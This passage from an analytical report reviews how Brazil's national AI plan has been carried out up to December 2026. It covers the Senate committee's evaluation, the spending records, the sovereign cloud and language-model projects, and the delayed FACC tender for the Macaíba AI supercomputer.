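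A low share is partly to be expected, because guides and research cost far less than supercomputers and Congress is responsible for regulation. The stronger criticism is that many of the plan's own projects would use AI in hospitals, schools and policing, where mistakes can do serious harm.

ITS Rio expected Bill 2338/2023 to classify 20 of the 37 immediate impact actions as high-risk, with up to 59 legal obligations each, or 68 for those that use generative AI. The spoken health record, which has a budget of R$2.5 million, is one of the high-risk actions that use generative AI. ITS Rio found that the plan includes no money for compliance and concluded that the government was speeding up the use of AI while Congress was slowing it down.

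These numbers are upper limits. ITS Rio added together the duties of developers, distributors and users, and it had to guess how regulators would classify each system. It also calls the obligations "brakes", which assumes that they mainly cause delay. But it is right that if the bill becomes law, agencies will need money for compliance that the plan has not provided.

The Senate's science committee took the opposite view of the bill in *Plano de Trabalho* (Senado Federal, 2025), its evaluation of federal AI policy. The committee argued that a policy without safeguards risks public rejection, lawsuits and paralysis, and that a faulty algorithm in SUS could directly affect people's lives. If so, compliance is part of the cost of a working health project, and the drafters should have budgeted for it from the start.

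## What has been carried out, August 2024 to December 2026

By November 2025, 25 of the plan's 54 structuring actions had produced results and another 15 had begun, according to MCTI's *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025). A year later, the government still had no supplier for the supercomputer, the plan's best-known purchase.

### Who answers for delivery

The Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation (CIT Digital) coordinates the plan under Decree 12,308 of 2024, and a working group led by the MCTI monitors individual actions. The group has 18 members, including the Civil House, BNDES, Finep and the ministries of finance, health, education and defence. The published membership list omits the agriculture ministry, despite its chatbot for farmers, as well as Serpro and Dataprev, the two state companies responsible for the sovereign cloud.

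The group saw the plan's monitoring dashboard at its meeting of 25 November 2025. The participating agencies supply the dashboard's information themselves. Members also agreed to meet every 60 days instead of monthly. They expected a report on the plan's first year in January 2026, along with quarterly bulletins.

The ministry's phrase for the 25 actions, "delivered results", is a looser standard than completion. One of its two examples is a call for proposals for National Institutes of Science and Technology, which are research networks. The call only opens the competition, before the research begins.

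The other example, an upgrade of the Santos Dumont supercomputer, did add computing power but began before the plan. The LNCC and Eviden, the supercomputing arm of the French company Atos, agreed on the US$19.4 million expansion on 27 March 2024, four months before Lula received the plan, according to gov.br's *Expansão do Supercomputador Santos Dumont*. The expansion was meant to add 17 petaflops, and Pesquisa FAPESP reported that Petrobras would pay about R$100 million for it. Atos' *Santos Dumont, LNCC supercomputer, receives fourfold upgrade* (2025) still describes the work as the first step in the plan.

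### Money committed and paid

Loans have been disbursed faster than grants. By August 2025, Finep and the FNDCT had paid out R$5.7 billion in AI credit, equal to about 45% of the credit planned through 2028, though some of that money may have gone to projects that began before the plan.

The government has published no comparable total for grants. A Finep agreement that runs until August 2030 commits R$960 million from the FNDCT to the supercomputer, about 17% of the fund's planned grants, but no supplier can receive any of this money until there is a contract.

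The fund does not seem short of money. Its 2025 budget for all programmes had about R$7.3 billion for grants and R$23.3 billion for loans, according to MCTI. The plan's grants, spread evenly over five years, would take about 15% of a grant budget that size a year. The delay to the supercomputer, at least, has come from the purchasing process.

The total is hard to establish, as the science committee of the Senado Federal explained in December 2025. The committee found no published table showing, for each year, which budget lines belong to the AI policy and how much the government had authorised and spent on each. It also found no public dashboard linking spending to targets and completed work. The MCTI had presented a dashboard days earlier, but the ministry's announcement describes the progress of actions and gives no spending figures.

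### The Senate's evaluation

The committee had questioned the plan's managers at a Senado Federal hearing in October 2025, attended by officials from the science, health and education ministries, the CGEE and the LNCC. In its evaluation two months later, the committee treated the plan and the EBIA as a single policy and judged them against nine criteria. It found that eight were partly met, including monitoring, budgeting and coordination.

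The committee rated risk management "insufficiently" met. It saw that the policy's drafters were aware of ethical and operational risks, but found no method for managing them, no systematic stress tests and no contingency plans for critical failures.

The senators also could not tell which body had the final say or who was directly responsible for results. They thought the coordinating bodies lacked clear powers, such as a veto or the right to make funding depend on common standards, and warned that coordination without such powers tends to be advisory. CIT Digital may therefore monitor a ministry's project without being able to correct it.

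Critics also complained that the plan lacked quantified targets and time limits, which the ministry had cut from the final text.

The committee's rapporteur, Senator Marcos Pontes, was Bolsonaro's science minister when the ministry adopted the EBIA, so he was judging his own strategy along with a rival government's plan. In his evaluation, he also faults the EBIA for lacking baseline indicators. The evaluation relies on official documents and public hearings, so it is better evidence of how the government manages the policy than of whether the projects work.

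### Language models, the cloud and public services

The plan's Portuguese-language model was due within 12 months. In *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, Vilela (2026) reported for the state news agency that a national large language model was still to be developed in August 2026. The government now connects the model to a computing project in Rio de Janeiro that is due to start operating in July 2027.

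The cloud is also at an early stage, although the plan sets a 2027 deadline for moving classified data to a sovereign one. On 20 August 2026 the management ministry, Serpro, BNDES and the Brazilian Agency for Industrial Development signed an agreement to prepare a project called the Brazilian Cloud. It would be a public-private partnership offering a national alternative to the large foreign providers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*.

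Machado da Costa (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*, that Serpro had finished testing equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and was negotiating its installation in the federal government's digital infrastructure. Installing it would be compatible with the plan, which defines a sovereign cloud by who runs it. Serpro could control the data and still depend on a foreign manufacturer for spare parts and new chips.

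The center for algorithmic transparency was supposed to open within 120 days. Two years later, Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026) lists "a structure focused on algorithmic transparency" among the measures Lula announced in August. If this is the same center, it is far behind schedule.

The Senate committee found no regular progress reports, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much public services have changed or check, for example, whether the spoken health record came into use within its planned year. The committee also found that the state had too few AI specialists and no permanent national programme to train the people who would build, manage and audit its systems.

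Health data is another obstacle. SUS serves almost the whole population, but its records follow different technical standards and are hard to combine. The senators recommended learning from the United States, where a programme created in 2009 paid health providers for proven use of digital records, not just for buying the technology. They suggested that Brazil's federal government could give money to states and municipalities that use data and AI to achieve measurable improvements in health.

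#### Research centers

Brazil has ten applied AI research centers, which the MCTI created with São Paulo's research foundation and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. BI0S, at the University of Campinas, works on medical diagnosis and biotechnology, and IARA, at the University of São Paulo, models urban systems. SENAI CIMATEC focuses on industry and robotics. The Senate committee credits the centers with publications, partnerships and new postgraduate courses.

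The centers are mainly an achievement of the older strategy, since the first ones date from 2020. Their funding depends on competitions and contributions from companies. The committee wanted to replace it with multi-year funding tied to results. It also wanted more centers in the North and Center-West, although the plan's drafters had found no money for new regional ones.

### From one supercomputer to two

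On 12 August 2026, the press reported that Lula had changed the supercomputer plan and would now spend about R$2 billion on two machines, one American and one Chinese (Jornal de Brasília, *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores*, 2026).

Lula announced the purchase eight days later in Rio Grande do Norte, in the Northeast. The first machine is to stand in a science park of the state's federal university in Macaíba, near Natal. A ministry commission had visited the town in April to assess the state's bid, according to the Santos Dumont Institute's *AI Supercomputer* (2026). The government chose the Northeast to reduce regional inequality and because the region has plenty of renewable energy. Rio Grande do Norte is Brazil's leading producer of wind power.

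The Macaíba machine would cost about R$1 billion and reach 7,200 petaflops. The LNCC would run the project, and companies, universities and governments would use the machine to train models and develop applications. Santos said it would be among the world's ten most powerful, a lower goal than the top five promised in 2024.

Whether even the new goal is achievable depends on what the ranking counts. The *Termo de Referência* (2026) from FACC, the foundation buying the machine, requires processors that can calculate with 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI, but lists 64-bit calculation only as desirable. The TOP500 ranks computers by 64-bit calculations, which are more precise and slower. For the same reason, the 7,200 petaflops may not be comparable with the 27 that Vilela gives for Santos Dumont. The site also limits the whole system to 3 megawatts, while the largest commercial AI data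 centers use hundreds, so a place in the top ten is plausible only if the list leaves them out.

In the second project, the National Education and Research Network (RNP), which connects Brazilian universities, would build computing infrastructure in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. The government expects to spend R$1.276 billion on it over five years. Besides the language models, it has promised technology transfer, training and joint work on a Brazilian software stack.

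Calling the first machine "American" was premature, because the government was about to open a tender for it. According to a summary of Reuters' reporting in China Economic Review's *Brazil splits new supercomputer project between US, China* (2026), officials expected the US chipmaker Nvidia to win, and Santos had told Folha de S.Paulo the same a week earlier. Naming the likely supplier before an open competition is awkward for a minister. Nvidia's chips could also reach Macaíba through another company, as they did in the Santos Dumont upgrade, which Eviden built.

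#### What the package costs

News outlets gave three totals for the August announcement. The tender's estimate of R$959 million and the R$1.276 billion for Rio add up to R$2.235 billion, which Diário de Notícias rounds to R$2.2 billion. China Economic Review gives R$2.3 billion because it rounds the two projects to R$1 billion and R$1.3 billion before adding them.

The third figure, R$2.5 billion, comes from Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). It is roughly R$200 million to R$300 million more than the total for the two computing projects. The chip programme that Lula announced the same day may account for some of the difference, since the newspaper mentions chip development in its breakdown.

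### The tender

FACC, a private foundation that supports the LNCC, is handling the purchase. It wants one company to supply the whole system, including processors, storage, networks, software, installation and five years of support, and it does not allow consortia. This makes a single supplier responsible if something fails, but it could also exclude companies that could bid only as a group.

Under its original terms, FACC would judge computing performance mostly by energy efficiency. Bidders would run standard industry tests on language models and report, for example, how many tokens (pieces of text) their system processed per second for each watt. FACC would score each result relative to the best one, and it required no minimum result on these tests.

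The foundation then changed how it would choose the winner:

| Criterion | Original weight | Revised weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical quality | 70% | 70% |
| National production | None | 20% |
| Price | 30% | 10% |

A low bid now counts for much less, and a company that manufactures in Brazil has a considerable advantage. But FACC did not clearly explain how it would score proof of local production, and the original document still contained formulas that gave price a 30% weight (Queiroz, 2026, *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*). With R$959 million at stake, a losing bidder would have good reason to challenge the result.

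FACC's amended terms also contradicted the draft contract by requiring the supplier to provide a performance guarantee of at least 10% of the contract's value, about R$96 million, when the draft required half that. Delivery could take up to 520 days, but bidders would lose points for exceeding 360. The supplier would receive a third of the price on signing, another third when the LNCC accepted the machine and the rest a year later. It would have to provide a guarantee for the full value of the first payment.

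FACC first moved the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November. On 29 October it cancelled the new session and ordered a consolidated version of the specifications. It had not set another date by 3 November, when Queiroz (2026) described the suspension in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*. The pause was probably sensible given the state of the documents, but FACC could have resolved many of these problems before inviting bids.

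#### When the machine could arrive

Once FACC republishes the documents, companies will have 35 working days to bid. If FACC republishes them in the first week of December 2026, it would open the bids in late January 2027. It would then have to evaluate them and deal with any appeals.

A supplier that signed a contract on 1 March 2027 and took 360 days would deliver in late February 2028. One that took all 520 days would deliver in early August 2028, and the LNCC would still have to test the machine. In August 2026 the government had expected operations to begin at the end of 2027. To meet that date, the supplier would now have to deliver in well under 360 days. If the machine arrived in August 2028, Brazilian researchers would have it for only the last few months of the plan.

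#### The election

Lula won re-election in the runoff on 25 October 2026, which removed one source of uncertainty for bidders. Before the vote, Queiroz had warned that they did not know whether a government led by Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, would support the purchase, because Bolsonaro's programme did not make his position clear. Queiroz found no evidence that the election had caused the first postponement.

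FACC suspended the tender four days after Lula's victory, so political continuity was not enough to keep it on schedule. Lula's new term covers the plan's last two years and the likely delivery date, but payments to the supplier will still depend on Finep having the money available and transferring it.

### How far the purchases reduce dependence

Lula presented the August package as a way into a market dominated by the United States and China. He told the audience that neither the Chinese nor the Americans were better than Brazilians. The government still expected to buy the technology for both computing projects from companies in those two countries.

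The 20% for national production may support Brazilian factories, but it would do little to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign suppliers for AI chips, the most important component. Bidders would prove national production through the Basic Production Process, the official list of manufacturing steps that a company must carry out in Brazil to qualify for tax benefits. A company could meet this requirement by making servers in Brazil with chips designed and manufactured abroad.

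Before the Macaíba machine is ready, the supplier must also provide computing power equal to at least 5% of the processors and storage in its offer. FACC extended the deadline for this from 90 to 180 days and allowed the supplier to use a remote cloud or a partner's facilities. Queiroz found no clear requirement that the cloud or facilities be in Brazil, so Brazilian users could temporarily be sending their data abroad under a contract meant to reduce that practice. FACC could easily fix this by adding a location requirement when it republishes the documents.

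Santos replied that 60% of Brazil's processing now takes place abroad and that the purchase would allow the country to do it domestically. The contract would require the supplier to transfer technology, work with Brazilian suppliers and help train 5,000 people in five years. FACC argues that without the machine, Brazil would remain dependent on foreign infrastructure.

This is a reasonable defence of owning a computer instead of renting one. The LNCC could decide who uses the machine, and FACC wants permanent, irrevocable licences for the software needed to operate it. FACC also offers extra points to bidders that share the designs of at least two earlier generations of servers, so that Brazilian engineers could learn to combine processors from different manufacturers. That would help with future purchases, but bidders don't have to share the designs.

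Buying from both the United States and China gives Brazil some protection if either restricts exports. It may also make software harder to manage, because programs written for one company's chips often need changes to run on another's. The government also has a project to develop chips based on RISC-V, an open design standard that companies can use without paying for a licence. The Eldorado Institute in Campinas will lead the work with partners in Barcelona, and the ministry expects it to take 10 to 15 years.
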